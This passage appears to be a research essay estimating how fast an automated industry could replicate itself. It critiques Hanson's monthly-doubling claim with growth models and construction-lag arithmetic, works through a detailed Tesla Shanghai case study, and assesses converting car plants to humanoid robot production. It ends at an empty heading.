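# How long factories take to produce their own mass, and what that says about how fast industry could replicate

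## The argument and its arithmetic

An industrial explosion is a hypothetical period of rapid, compounding growth in physical production, which would begin once machines could build more machines without human labour. Economists and AI researchers who write about it disagree mostly about its speed. They usually express speed as a doubling time, the time a whole productive system, including everything it needs to run, takes to double in size. The world economy now doubles roughly every fifteen years. Estimates for a fully automated economy range from a week to a few years.

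The shortest estimates of replication time are based on the observation that a busy ordinary factory can produce its own weight in goods fairly quickly. A plant's own-mass time is its mass divided by the mass of goods it produces per week or year. A 40,000-tonne plant that ships 5,000 tonnes a week has an own-mass time of eight weeks. Its own-value time is its replacement cost divided by the value it produces per year. That value can be measured as shipments, which are everything the plant sells, or as value added, which is shipments minus the cost of the parts, materials and services the plant buys. Using value added gives a longer time, and a much longer one for a plant that buys its parts nearly finished.

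Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, is the best-known source of the argument from factories to fast growth. It has four steps:

1. A factory makes its own mass in goods within weeks or months.
2. Those goods could be more factory instead of consumer products.
3. Human labour is what stops this from compounding today, because new factories need new workers and the supply of workers grows slowly.
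4. If machines did all the work, industry could turn its output into more industry and double in months.

Hanson states the argument most directly in *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He writes that factories usually double physical capital in "a few weeks to a few months". But extra capital is little use without extra workers, so economies must grow mainly through innovation. Good substitutes for almost all human workers would remove that limit, and the economy could then double every month or so.

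*Brain Emulation Economies*, Hanson's 2015 article for Angle Journal, gives the history behind the step about labour. Farming societies could easily add people and tools, but good land was limited, so each extra worker produced less than the one before. Industrial societies have enough land and build machines quickly, but they are short of skilled workers, so adding machines alone also brings diminishing returns. If factories could make the workers too, those diminishing returns would disappear. The workers Hanson has in mind are "ems", computer models of particular human brains that anyone with the hardware could copy like a file. The four steps don't depend on that technology, and robots run by another kind of AI would serve as well, provided they could do the jobs.

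Hanson gave factories a smaller role in an earlier essay for IEEE Spectrum, *Economics of the Singularity*. He wrote there that making and retiring machine workers at will "could easily double or quadruple growth rates". That alone would cut the world's doubling time from fifteen years to between four and eight. He attributed the rest of the acceleration to falling computer prices and faster innovation in computers. In the later blog post, factories and machine workers alone are enough to bring the doubling time down to a month.

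### Where the months come from

The post gives no data or source for its range. It also doesn't specify whether "capital" means tonnes of machinery or its value in dollars, or whether the factories make their own parts or buy them.

A matching passage appears in Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016, revised 2018), which describes an economy run by ems. Hanson's George Mason colleague Bryan Caplan quotes it in a 2016 critique on the economics website Econlib. Citing a 2011 paper by Jones and colleagues, Hanson says that special 3D printers can print about half of their own components in about three days of constant use. If making the other half took just as long, the printer could copy itself in six days. If it took ten times as long, the total would be 33 days. Hanson concludes that present manufacturing technology can replicate itself in a few weeks to a few months, and he adopts a doubling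 time of one month for the rest of the book.

Only the first half of that sum is a measurement. The factor of ten is an assumption about the parts the printer could not make. In machines of this type, those include the motors and electronics, which are made in large, specialised factories. The three days also cover only printing, not assembly. The argument starts from a factory's mass and output, but neither the post nor the passage Caplan quotes gives those figures for any actual factory.

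Hanson reaches a similar number separately, from economic history. In the IEEE Spectrum essay he describes a hunting era in which the human population doubled about every quarter of a million years, a farming era with a doubling time of about 900 years, and an industrial era with a doubling time of about fifteen. Each transition multiplied the growth rate by between 60 and 250. Another transition of that size, he writes, would bring the doubling time to between a week and a month. (Dividing fifteen years by 60 and by 250 gives about three months and about three weeks.) The book repeats this reasoning and describes it as "only a weak clue". The reasoning rests on two transitions, or four if one accepts Hanson's more speculative earlier eras, and does not depend on how long factories take to make their own mass.

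### The AK model

The theory that connects the factory to the economy is what economists call an AK model. A standard growth model has output depending on both labour and capital:

Y = A · L^α · K^(1−α)

Y is output, L is labour, K is capital such as machines and buildings, and A is the level of technology. The exponent α is labour's weight, commonly set to 0.7. At that value, doubling the machines but not the workers multiplies output by 2^0.3, an increase of 23 per cent. Doubling the machines again adds another 23 per cent but costs twice as much. Doubling both workers and machines doubles output.

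Now suppose that firms can buy workers in the same way as they buy machines. Labour becomes one more kind of capital, firms acquire the two in whatever proportion works best, and output rises in step with the combined stock. The equation shrinks to Y = AK, which gives the model its name. If the economy reinvests a share s of its output, and a share δ of its capital wears out each year, the growth rate is

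g = sA − δ

The size of K does not appear on the right-hand side, so the economy grows at the same rate however large it gets, until something the model leaves out, such as land or ore, runs short.

In this reduced equation, A is output per unit of capital per year, or one divided by the own-value time. Doubling every month means a continuous growth rate of about 8.3 per year. Even if the economy reinvested everything and nothing wore out, its capital would have to produce its own worth in about six weeks. The model implies exponential growth but doesn't determine whether A is 8 or 0.3, which is why Hanson's version depends so heavily on the factory figure.

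Formal models that use economy-wide numbers give slower growth. Hanson built one in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, using assumptions he called conservative. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reports that output in Hanson's model grows at 4.3 per cent a year before machine intelligence. Afterwards it grows at about the rate at which computing improves, which Hanson took to be 40 per cent a year, so output doubles about every two years. Yet *Next Big Thing*, an article from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), reports Hanson as saying that simple growth models "can easily allow" doubling in a month, a week or less. Both statements can be true, since a simple model allows nearly any growth rate if A is large enough.

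Erdil and Besiroglu calculate what it would take for growth to pass 30 per cent a year in an economy that invests in AI workers and ordinary capital, with technology held constant. They find that an AI worker must cost no more than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is again the share of output saved. They estimate that a human brain performs perhaps 3 × 10^22 operations a year and that a dollar buys hardware that does about 2 × 10^18 a year, so the hardware to match one worker costs around $15,000. At that price the economy has to save about 20 per cent of its output, which many countries have done.

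Growth of 30% a year means doubling every two years and eight months. If we ignore wear, the same formula gives a doubling time of five or six months for an economy that has $15,000 AI workers and saves all its output. To double every month, it would need workers costing about $1,300. The estimated cost of a worker covers computing and electricity but not a robot body, so the true cost would be higher for factory work.

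The general result is not very controversial among people who build these models. Trammell and Korinek (2023) reviewed the literature in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* and found robust support for the claim that growth would rise dramatically if production were fully automatic and machines could replicate themselves. Erdil and Besiroglu add that growth would accelerate, instead of holding steady, if the economy also invested output in research and the returns to research did not fall too quickly. Assuming a constant A is cautious in that respect. But a dramatic rise could mean growth of anything from 20 per cent a year to a doubling every week.

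### Caplan's objection

Caplan called monthly doubling the book's "single craziest claim". He granted that the 3D-printer argument had some superficial appeal but listed the obstacles he expected: zoning, other regulation, natural resources, suitable locations, and things going wrong. He also argued that if ems were bad at even one crucial task, humans would have to do it at human speed. He said he would be amazed if an em economy even doubled the world's annual growth rate. In *Hanson's Predictions*, a later post on his blog Bet On It that went through five random pages of the book, he accepted that an em economy would grow "much faster" but took this to mean a few extra percentage points a year.

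Caplan's underlying objection was that almost all fantastic claims are false, so a claim like this one starts with a probability near zero, and a couple of thin arguments cannot raise it much. In a short summary for Econlib, he wrote that the claim needed extraordinary evidence that Hanson "definitely does not possess", and that the world economy would never double even in a year.

Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that people could have used the same reasoning to rule out the jump from foraging to farming, or from farming to industry. Obstacles probably did delay both, but societies eventually overcame them. He agreed that the present economy tolerates many delays that would have to go, and said the book was mainly about what happens once they are gone. In *Caplan Debate Status* he added that Caplan seemed to accept the standard growth models' predictions and to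 reject the result only because of bottlenecks.

Caplan did not quite accept the models either. In a 2016 rejoinder, also on Econlib, he accused Hanson of applying growth theory mechanically to a situation it wasn't designed for. He also argued that an economy doubling every month would have to overcome bottlenecks faster and faster, because each doubling brings new shortages and leaves less time to fix them. He put the chance of monthly doubling, if ems existed, at one in a million at best.

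Caplan is right that the evidence is thin. Hanson's published case rests on a range without a source, a 3D printer that makes about half its own parts, and an extrapolation from a handful of historical eras. But Caplan's bottlenecks are no better documented. He does not say how long zoning or a metal shortage would delay a doubling, and many growth rates lie between his few percentage points and Hanson's doubling in a month. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, raised this in a comment under the short summary, asking which bottleneck no advance in technology could double in a year. Erdil and Besiroglu similarly complain that the sceptical literature in general has too few numbers. They also concede part of Caplan's point, that a forecast of explosive growth takes economic models outside the range in which anyone has tested them.

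Later versions of the argument give a doubling time of about a year, roughly twelve times as long as the figure in Hanson's *The Age of Em*. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, estimate that robots and factories using current physical technology could replicate themselves about once a year. Damon Binder gets a similar doubling time in *The AI Industrial Explosion* from US data on what industries buy from each other. Doubling every year would still be astonishingly fast growth, and would still make Caplan wrong.

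### From own-mass time to doubling time

Call the own-mass time T. A plant of mass M then makes M/T tonnes of goods per week. Suppose that all of those goods are plant, and that each tonne starts producing at the moment it leaves the line. The mass of the plant grows at a rate of M/T, which is exponential growth with

g = 1/T

The doubling time is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by the growth rate g, or 0.69T. With T at 8 weeks, the system doubles in about 5.5 weeks. This is shorter than T because each new tonne of plant helps to make later ones. If new plant could start work only when all of it was finished, doubling would take the full 8 weeks. If the owners put only a share s of the output into new plant, the growth rate falls from 1/T to s/T, and at a share of one half the doubling time is about 11 weeks.

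If Hanson's "few weeks to a few months" describes own-mass times and means three weeks to three months, the formula gives doubling times of about two to nine weeks. His choice of one month falls inside that range, which does not yet allow for construction.

Real plants do not start work when their parts leave the line. Somebody has to ship the parts, prepare a site, put up the building, install the machines and get them running properly. The construction lag, L, is the delay between making the parts of a new plant and that plant producing at its normal rate. With a lag, the plant that comes into use this week consists of parts made L weeks ago, by a system that was smaller then. In steady growth it was smaller by a factor of e^(−gL), so

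g = (1/T) · e^(−gL)

The growth rate g appears on both sides of the equation, so one finds it by trial or with a computer. For T = 8 weeks and L = 26 weeks, a short lag for a large plant, g is about 4.2 per cent a week and the doubling time is about 16.5 weeks. The lag cuts the rate by two thirds, from 12.5 per cent, because the system roughly triples in 26 weeks, so the parts entering service today were made when it was a third of its present size. For every tonne of plant at work, nearly two tonnes are still on building sites.

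The table gives doubling times in weeks for some other combinations.

| Own-mass time | No lag | 13-week lag | 26-week lag | 52-week lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 2.8 | 8.3 | 12.2 | 18.8 |
| 8 weeks | 5.5 | 11.9 | 16.5 | 24.4 |
| 13 weeks | 9.0 | 15.9 | 21.1 | 30.0 |

A system can double in less time than it takes to build a plant because the existing plant keeps producing in the meantime. With a year's lag and an own-mass time of 8 weeks, it makes more than six times its own mass in parts before the first of them starts work. A long lag slows growth a good deal but doesn't stop it. It also reduces the advantage of a fast factory. Cutting the own-mass time from 13 weeks to 4 shortens the doubling time by more than two thirds when there is no lag, but by about two fifths when the lag is 26 weeks.

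Erdil and Besiroglu, who modelled the investment delay as a moving average of past spending, report that it makes only a minor difference to their result. This is consistent with the argument above, because they considered growth of around 30 per cent a year, and an economy growing at that rate changes little in half a year. In the equation above, a 26-week lag lowers a growth rate of 30 per cent by about an eighth, but it lowers the rate by two thirds when the own-mass time is 8 weeks. Construction delays therefore matter much more to a forecast that the economy will double every month than to one that it will double every two or three years.

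### What the inference needs

The formulas turn an own-mass time into a doubling time only under certain conditions.

- The output has to be of the right kind. T divides one mass by another as if they were the same stuff. A plant that makes its own mass in cars every 8 weeks has a T of 8 weeks and has not made a single press, robot or roof beam. The argument needs the plant, or one like it, to be able to make those things at a comparable number of tonnes per week.

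- Something has to supply all the inputs, in amounts that grow as fast as the plant does. If the factory buys steel, parts and electricity, then the steelworks, the parts makers and the power stations have to double as well, and their mass belongs in the sum. A reader commenting on Hanson's post at Overcoming Bias made the point with a factory that clones itself whenever a human pushes a button. Its growth ends up depending on the number of humans available to push buttons. The reader's general rule was that a thing grows exponentially only if it can produce every one of its own components, and that otherwise the slowest-growing input sets the pace.

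- Labour must not be scarce anywhere in the loop. Replacing the people on the production line is only part of this, since people also mine the ore, drive the trucks, put up the buildings and repair the machines when they break.

- Lags have to be short compared with the own-mass time. When L is as long as T, the doubling time is already about three quarters longer than the simple formula gives, and at three times T it is about three times as long.

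## A car plant: Tesla in Shanghai

Tesla's car plant in Shanghai is one of the real factories that best suit the argument. It is large and runs almost without pause, and its builders finished it so quickly that both Binder and *The Industrial Explosion* cite it as an example of fast construction. It makes two electric cars, the Model 3 saloon and the larger Model Y.

The plant completed its five millionth car on 7 December 2026, 364 days after its four millionth, according to Xinhua's *Tesla's Shanghai Gigafactory rolls out 5 millionth vehicle* (2026). A million cars in a year is one every 31 seconds, counting nights and holidays. Gasgoo's *Tesla's Shanghai Plant Shifts Gears as Exports Overtake Domestic Sales* (2026) gives a slightly lower design capacity of just over 950,000 cars a year. Davidson and Hadshar expect automated factories to gain a good deal from working day and night, but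 people working in shifts already keep the Shanghai plant running around the clock, so robots could add few extra hours there.

A Model 3 weighs roughly 1.8 tonnes and a Model Y between 1.9 and 2.1. At an average of 1.9 tonnes per car, the plant ships 1.9 million tonnes of cars a year, or about 36,500 tonnes a week. More than a thousand trucks bring in supplies each day, according to a Chinese newspaper article (Guanhai, 2025). Dividing the plant's daily output by a thousand trucks gives about five tonnes per truck, which is reasonable for bulky parts such as seats and bumpers.

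### What the plant weighs

Tesla has not published the plant's mass, so it can only be estimated roughly. The site covers 865,000 square metres, and some of its buildings have more than one storey. Tesla's Texas plant has 930,000 square metres of floor and its older Californian plant has 510,000, so 800,000 is a fair guess for Shanghai.

Most of the weight is concrete. A factory floor 30 centimetres thick weighs about 0.7 tonnes per square metre. Shanghai's coastal ground is soft, so the buildings stand on piles. The piles and other foundations might add another half a tonne per square metre. The steel frame, roof and walls are light by comparison. The machinery estimate below multiplies typical weights for single items, such as 400 tonnes for one of the very large casting machines that form car underbodies, by the assumed number of each at the plant. Guanhai reports more than 500 welding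 robots. The table allows for twice that number, to cover robots that do other jobs.

| Part of the plant | Basis of the estimate | Tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Presses and dies | 3 press lines at 3,000 t, 300 dies at 20 t | 15,000 |
| Casting machines | 8 at 400 t, plus furnaces and dies | 5,000 |
| Body shops | 1,000 robots at 5 t with their fixtures, plus conveyors | 10,000 |
| Paint shops | Tanks, ovens, booths and ducts | 12,000 |
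| Assembly, battery and motor lines | Allowance | 8,000 |
| Power, air, cooling and ventilation | Allowance | 10,000 |
| **All machinery** | | **60,000** |
| Ground floors | 0.7 t per m² | 560,000 |
| Piles and foundations | 0.5 t per m² | 400,000 |
| Frame, roof and walls | 0.1 t per m² | 80,000 |
| Upper floors, pits and the rest | 0.2 t per m² | 160,000 |
| **All buildings** | 1.5 t per m² | **1,200,000** |

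The machinery total could easily be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. The buildings could weigh between half a million and two million tonnes, assuming one to two tonnes per square metre and a floor area of 500,000 to a million square metres.

Dividing each mass by the plant's weekly output gives the own-mass time. The plant produces the mass of its machinery in about 1.6 weeks, with a range of one to three weeks. If the buildings are included, it takes about 34 weeks, with a range of roughly 15 to 58.

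### What the plant is worth

Estimates of the investment also vary, though by less. The Project Management Institute's *Most Influential Projects 2020* (2020) puts the first phase at $2 billion. By October 2020 that phase could make 250,000 cars a year, according to the quarterly results in Tesla's *Form 8-K* (2020). That is $8,000 per car of yearly capacity, or $8 billion for a plant that makes a million cars a year. The B1M's *Progress on Tesla's Shanghai "Gigafactory" Revealed*, released during construction, estimated the investment at $7.3 billion.

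Tesla's accounts suggest a lower figure. Its long-lived assets outside the United States and Germany, only some of which are in Shanghai, came to $4.6 billion at the end of 2025, according to the extract in edgar.tools' *Segment Reporting and Information about Geographic Areas* (2026). But that figure is after depreciation, and a new copy of the plant would cost more. Some of the later growth also seems to have been cheap. *Tesla Announces $188M Production Capacity Expansion In Shanghai* (Mihalascu, 2021) reports one expansion of 1.2 billion yuan. A replacement cost of $6 billion is a reasonable middle figure.

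Prices in China give a range for the value of the output. The long Model Y, one of the more expensive versions, sells for 339,000 yuan, according to SMM's *Tesla's Gigafactory Shanghai rolls out its 4 millionth vehicle as production tempo accelerates*. In 2020 Tesla cut the price of the Model 3 to 249,900 yuan. Before China's 13 per cent sales tax, these prices are roughly $41,000 and $30,000. If the average car brings in $33,000, shipments are worth $33 billion a year, and the own-value time measured by shipments is 6/33 of a year, or a little over nine weeks.

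Tesla does not report value added for Shanghai, but it can be estimated from its main components, which are profit, wages and depreciation. Tesla's *Q3 2019 Update* (2019) gives a gross margin on cars of 20.8 per cent of revenue for that quarter, excluding the emission credits Tesla sells to other carmakers. The same calculation for a year later gives just under 24 per cent. Gross margin is calculated after deducting factory wages and depreciation, so both must be added back. The plant had about 20,000 workers in 2023. At $20,000 each, their pay is $0.4 billion, and depreciation on a $6 billion plant might be $0.5 billion. Together they add less than three percentage points. Value added is therefore about a quarter of shipments, or $8.25 billion a year, and suppliers account for the other three quarters.

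On that basis the own-value time is about 38 weeks, though it may well be longer now. Tesla's *Q1 2026 Update* (2026) shows that the company's operating margin fell from 9.2 per cent in the third quarter of 2020 to 4.2 per cent in the first quarter of 2026. If the margin on cars has dropped by a similar amount, value added is nearer a fifth of shipments and the own-value time is 47 weeks. The margin also pays for design and software work that Tesla does in the United States, so some of this value does not come from the Shanghai plant.

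### Why the four answers differ

There are now four answers for one factory: 1.6 weeks, 34 weeks, 9 weeks and 38 weeks. Prices explain most of the spread. For any plant,

own-value time by shipments = own-mass time × (plant's cost per kilogram ÷ product's price per kilogram)

A $33,000 car that weighs 1,900 kilograms sells for about $17 a kilogram. The whole plant costs less than $5 a kilogram because nearly all of it is concrete, so it takes 9 weeks to produce its own value in cars, compared with 34 weeks to produce its own mass. If the machines account for $4 billion of the plant's $6 billion cost, they cost around $67 a kilogram, four times as much as the cars. They then take 6 weeks to produce their own value, compared with 1.6 weeks for their own mass.

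The main trouble with mass as a measure is that the result depends so much on whether the building is counted. The time is very short without it, but a kilogram of robot or press is harder to make than a kilogram of car. Counting the building adds 32 weeks, and the total then depends mostly on how thick the floor is. Concrete is cheap and quick to produce, so those extra weeks reveal little about how hard the plant would be to copy. Money is a better guide to the effort involved, though it also includes profits, taxes and local wages.

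The last step, from 9 weeks to 38, comes from crediting Tesla only with the work it does itself, not from any change in mass.

### The assembly objection

The weight of the cars the plant ships includes everything in them, though most of it was made elsewhere. Steel arrives in coils and aluminium in ingots. The battery cells, tyres, glass, seats and electronics arrive finished. Tesla presses, casts, welds and paints the bodies itself, so Shanghai is more than a pure assembly plant, but the body is perhaps a quarter of the car's weight and is made from metal produced by other companies.

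The objection almost invalidates own-mass time when output is measured by mass, because a car plant doesn't create mass. Own-mass time only measures how fast material passes through the plant. A car wash handles its own weight in cars within hours, but that doesn't mean car washes could double every day. Own-mass time even gets shorter when a factory does less of the work itself. If Tesla sold its presses and dies to a neighbouring firm and bought the panels back, its machinery would weigh 45,000 tonnes instead of 60,000, and its own-mass time would fall from 1.6 weeks to 1.2, although nobody would be making cars any faster. Value added handles this case much better, since Tesla would give up the value of the pressing along with the presses.

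Tesla's second factory in Shanghai is a more extreme example. The Megafactory builds Megapacks, container-sized batteries for power grids, largely by assembling bought cells. It cost $200 million and has a planned output of 10,000 units a year, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Tesla battery Megafactory in Shanghai launches production* (2025). Even if a Megapack sold for only $500,000, full output would be worth $5 billion a year, and the own-value time by shipments would be two weeks. That time is so short mostly because it leaves out the cell factories, and the mines and chemical works that supply them, which need far more capital.

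The car plant depends on its surroundings in the same way. Xinhua reports that it has more than 400 Chinese tier-one suppliers (firms that sell directly to Tesla) and that 98 per cent of its components are local. That figure is not a share of the car's value, and it includes parts Tesla makes. Cui Dongshu, who heads the China Passenger Car Association, credits the plant's efficiency to coordination among suppliers within four hours' reach. When production began in late 2019, only about 30 per cent of the car came from China, and existing suppliers abroad supplied the rest. One new plant can start that way because other firms have spare capacity, which they would not have if every plant were doubling at once.

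Tesla's suppliers, and the firms that supply them, account for about $25 billion of the $33 billion in cars that the plant ships each year. *The Industrial Explosion* uses a ratio for US manufacturing of roughly two dollars of physical capital for each dollar of yearly value added. If the same ratio holds along Tesla's supply chain, the upstream capital is worth $50 billion, eight times as much as the car plant. The whole chain then has $56 billion of capital and ships $33 billion in cars a year, so its own-value time is 1.7 years, or 88 weeks.

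The 88-week estimate is crude. It would be shorter if it accounted for Chinese factories, which probably cost less than American ones for the same output, and for suppliers, which may run longer hours. It would be longer if it accounted for mines and power stations, which need more capital per dollar of output than most factories. Still, only a very large error would bring the estimate back down to 9 weeks.

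### Would a works that makes its own steel escape this?

One reply is that limiting a factory to assembly is a business choice. A company could put the steelworks, the glassworks and the parts makers on the same site, and the factory would then not depend on outside suppliers for them.

Henry Ford came close to building such a place. His River Rouge complex near Detroit, finished in the late 1920s, had its own docks, coke ovens, blast furnaces, steel mill, glassworks and power station. It took in ore and coal by ship and turned out finished cars. Popular histories put its peak at about 1.5 million square metres of floor and 4,000 vehicles a day. These figures allow only a rough estimate, partly because the Rouge also made parts for Ford's assembly plants elsewhere. A Ford of that period weighed about a tonne, so the plant produced about 24,000 tonnes of cars in a six-day week. At Shanghai's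 1.5 tonnes per square metre, the buildings alone would have weighed about 2.2 million tonnes. That gives an own-mass time of about 90 weeks, not counting the furnaces and machines.

The same calculation gave 34 weeks for Shanghai. Some of the difference comes from lighter cars and 1920s methods, so the comparison does not show how much is due to integration. But a vertically integrated works should take longer to produce its own mass, because it reduces reliance on outside suppliers by adding their buildings and machines to the total. Even the Rouge was not fully self-sufficient, since Ford still bought many of its machine tools.

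### Building the plant and getting it up to speed

The best-known figure for Shanghai's construction is 168 days, which Binder treats as about six months. PMI says these were working days, counted from permitting to the final electrical work. That is nearly eight months at five days a week, or about six and a half months at six days a week. Tesla counted ten months from breaking ground in January 2019 to being ready for production in October. The main building for the second phase went up in under five months.

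Even ten months is very quick, as most factories take one to two years. Crews in Shanghai worked several shifts, the city government was keen to help, and Tesla had already learned from its mistakes in building a Model 3 line in California. Tesla reported that the new plant cost about 65 per cent less per unit of capacity than the American one. The ten months also leave out some lead time. Tesla won the land in October 2018, and suppliers had to start making the presses and paint ovens well before they could be installed.

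A new plant takes time to reach full output. Tesla delivered the first cars in December 2019 and was making about 1,000 a week in early 2020, with one shift. The pandemic then closed the factory for nearly two weeks. In October 2020 Tesla announced that Model 3 production in Shanghai had reached its designed rate, about ten months after the first deliveries. Construction had taken as long. The Megafactory's ramp has been slower. The Lin-gang Special Area, the development zone where both plants stand, forecast that construction would take seven months, and production began in February 2025. According to Tesla North's *Tesla’s Shanghai Megafactory Doubles Output in Just 5 Months* (2026), the plant made just over 2,000 Megapacks in the rest of that year, about a fifth of the planned annual rate.

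The plant took 21 months to go from groundbreaking to full output, far longer than its own-mass time of 1.6 weeks. A plant running at full output for 21 months would ship more than fifty times the weight of its own machinery.

Binder points out that the effective lag is only about half the construction time, because builders bring materials to the site gradually. If they do so evenly over six months, the first concrete waits six months to become useful and the last machine hardly waits at all, so the average wait is three months. He thinks robot crews working round the clock could build a factory in three to six months, which would cut the lag to two or three months.

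Binder's rule, which counts half the construction period as lag, depends on when the costly parts of a plant are installed. In a car plant the foundations go in first and the machines last, so the average tonne is tied up for more than half the construction period and the average dollar for less. Since the dollars matter more, the rule may slightly overstate the lag. It also leaves out the ramp-up. If output climbs steadily from zero to the full rate over ten months, the owners lose as much production as if the finished plant had stood idle for five. For Shanghai, the construction lag is therefore about five months for building and five for the ramp-up, or 43 weeks in total. This excludes the two months in between, when Tesla was still finalising its manufacturing licence.

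The next table puts that lag into the formula for steady growth, with the simplifying assumptions that the factory could make more plant instead of cars and that nothing wears out.

| Measure for Shanghai | Own-mass or own-value time (weeks) | Doubling time, no lag (weeks) | Doubling time, 43-week lag (weeks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass, machinery only | 1.6 | 1.1 | 12 |
| Value, shipments | 9 | 7 | 23 |
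| Mass, with buildings | 34 | 24 | 46 |
| Value, value added | 38 | 26 | 48 |
| Value, whole supply chain | 88 | 61 | 86 |

Only the first two rows resemble Hanson's few weeks to a few months, and only those two include the suppliers' work in Tesla's output while leaving out the suppliers' factories. Even so, neither gives a doubling time of a month once the lag is included. If robots cut the lag to three months, the doubling time in the machinery-only row would fall to about six weeks, but the one in the supply-chain row would still be about 70 weeks.

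## Converting the car industry to robots

Car plants could help industry grow by making robots instead of cars, as Carl Shulman, a researcher who has advised the grant-maker Open Philanthropy on AI, suggested in a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*. He was describing what might happen once AI had overtaken people at most mental work. Better software could spread at once to every computer, but robots would be scarce, because their makers produce only hundreds of thousands a year. The car industry makes over 60 million cars a year and has revenue of over $2 trillion. Shulman said that if it made a similar mass of robots instead, it could produce a billion human-sized ones a year.

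The switch could start before robots can build robots, because AIs could guide human workers through a phone and a headset. People with no training could then do skilled assembly. Shulman expected many people to be available for these jobs, since AI would have taken over much of the office work.

Sixty million cars at 1.5 tonnes each weigh 90 million tonnes, enough for a billion robots of 90 kg. Newer figures that include vans, trucks and buses give a higher total. The world made 96.4 million motor vehicles in 2025, according to OICA's *Auto industry growth shifted east in 2025 amid global repositioning*. UC Davis puts the average new light vehicle at 1,530 kg in 2022. At that weight, the 2025 output comes to about 147 million tonnes, or 1.6 billion robots.

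### Why start from mass

Shulman compares two products of the same industry, whereas own-mass time compares a factory with its product. The weight of the factory floor therefore doesn't matter, and neither does the share of the work carmakers leave to their suppliers, as long as the suppliers convert too. The argument requires only that an industry able to make a tonne of cars can make roughly a tonne of robots.

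The car industry is a good place to start. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, points out that a humanoid uses much the same kinds of parts as a car: metal, motors, batteries, electronics and sensors. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *How quickly could robots scale up* adds that neither product needs a clean room or exotic materials, and that Tesla makes both. Measuring by mass also avoids relying on prices, which would change a great deal if machines did all the work.

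But a car gets much of its weight from sheet steel, glass, tyres and seats. A humanoid needs little of these, and packs its motors and joints far more densely. Another commenter in the same discussion thought this called for a large adjustment, and prices give some idea of its size.

### Dollars per kilogram

Shulman acknowledged that cars are worth "somewhat less" per kilogram than high-end robots. IBISWorld's *Global Automobile & Light-Duty Motor Vehicle Manufacturing* puts the car industry's revenue at $2.6 trillion in 2026. That works out to $27,000 for each of 96.4 million vehicles, or about $18 a kilogram. The true figure is slightly higher, because the revenue excludes heavy trucks and the vehicle count includes them. American cars cost more, with the average new one selling for $49,855 in July, according to Kelley Blue Book's *New-Vehicle Prices Trend Higher in July as Incentives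 Decline* (2026). Jalopnik's *Here's How Much The Average Car Weighs These Days* gives an average weight of 4,354 pounds, or 1,975 kg.

For humanoids, Binder gives a price of about $13,500 for the child-sized G1 made by the Chinese firm Unitree, and a reported target of $20,000 for Tesla's full-sized Optimus. The G1 weighs about 35 kg. Tesla has announced weights between 57 and 73 kg for versions of Optimus, and the table uses 60 kg for all full-sized humanoids. According to Fortune (2026), Bank of America analysts estimate that the parts of a Chinese humanoid cost $35,000 in 2025 and that Western pilot models cost $90,000 to $100,000 to produce.

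| Product | Price or cost | Mass (kg) | Dollars per kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average vehicle, worldwide | $27,000 | 1,530 | 18 |
| Average new vehicle, US | $49,855 | 1,975 | 25 |
| Large welding robot | $50,000 | 1,000 | 50 |
| Unitree G1 | $13,500 | 35 | 390 |
| Tesla Optimus, target price | $20,000 | 60 | 330 |
| Chinese humanoid, parts only | $35,000 | 60 | 580 |
| Western pilot humanoid | $95,000 | 60 | 1,600 |

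"Somewhat less" is a fair description if the robot is a one-tonne welding arm that costs $50,000, the price Shulman mentions for the better industrial models. It doesn't fit humanoids such as the G1 and Optimus, which cost 13 to 22 times as much per kilogram as a car, using the target price for Optimus.

Low production volume accounts for a good part of that. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that manufacturers made only about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, compared with about 81,000 four-legged robots. It also describes how Chinese firms undercut the American pioneer Boston Dynamics on four-legged robots by more than 90 per cent. A basic model now costs about $1,600 and weighs around 15 kg, so it sells for a little over $100 a kilogram, even though production is tiny by the car industry's standards. It has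 no hands, though, and far fewer joints than a humanoid.

Bank of America expects the parts of a Chinese humanoid to cost less than $17,000 by 2030, when annual shipments reach 1.2 million. Growth from 16,000 shipments a year to 1.2 million is a little over six doublings, so the cost would fall by about 11 per cent with each doubling. If that continued until makers reached a billion robots a year, the parts would cost about $5,500 per robot, or $90 a kilogram. That is still five times the price of a car per kilogram, probably because a robot's parts are harder to make. If the cost instead fell by 20 per cent per doubling after 2030, roughly as it did for solar panels, it would drop to about $33 a kilogram and the gap would almost close.

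Nobody knows which rate would hold over such a long stretch. The lower one seems safer, because some of the expensive parts, such as precision gears, are already made by the million and have less room to get cheaper.

### How many robots is that?

If we measure the car industry's capacity by its $2.6 trillion of yearly revenue instead of its tonnage, it could make 130 million robots a year at the Optimus target price, or about 470 million at $5,500 each.

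Floor space gives an even lower number. Denain and Rivière looked at RoboFab, the 70,000-square-foot factory where the American firm Agility makes humanoid robots. The factory's target is 10,000 robots a year, which Denain and Rivière cut to 6,000 as more realistic. That is about 0.09 robots per square foot a year, close to the roughly 0.1 vehicles per square foot that car factories make. At that rate, a converted car plant would make about as many robots as it used to make cars.

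| Measure of capacity | Assumption | Robots per year |
|---|---|---|
| Mass, Shulman's figures | 90 kg per robot | 1 billion |
| Mass, 2025 output | 90 kg per robot | 1.6 billion |
| Revenue | $5,500 per robot | 470 million |
| Revenue | $20,000 per robot | 130 million |
| Floor space | 0.09 robots per square foot | 87 million |

The floor-space figure is uncertain because RoboFab is small and new, currently makes no more than 500 robots a year, and a mature factory could probably fit smaller products closer together. But the low estimates are all low because much of the work in making a machine depends on how many parts it has, and a humanoid with 30 or 40 powered joints has about as many electric motors as a modern car, counting those that move the windows and wipers.

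Shulman responded to the price gap by arguing that AI would remove most wage costs. This would make both robots and cars cheaper, so it would narrow the gap only if labour now makes up a larger share of a robot's price than of a car's. That is likely while people assemble robots in small batches.

A range of 100 million to 500 million robots a year therefore seems easier to defend than a billion. Even the low end is about 6,000 times the number of humanoids made in 2025.

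### The wartime precedent

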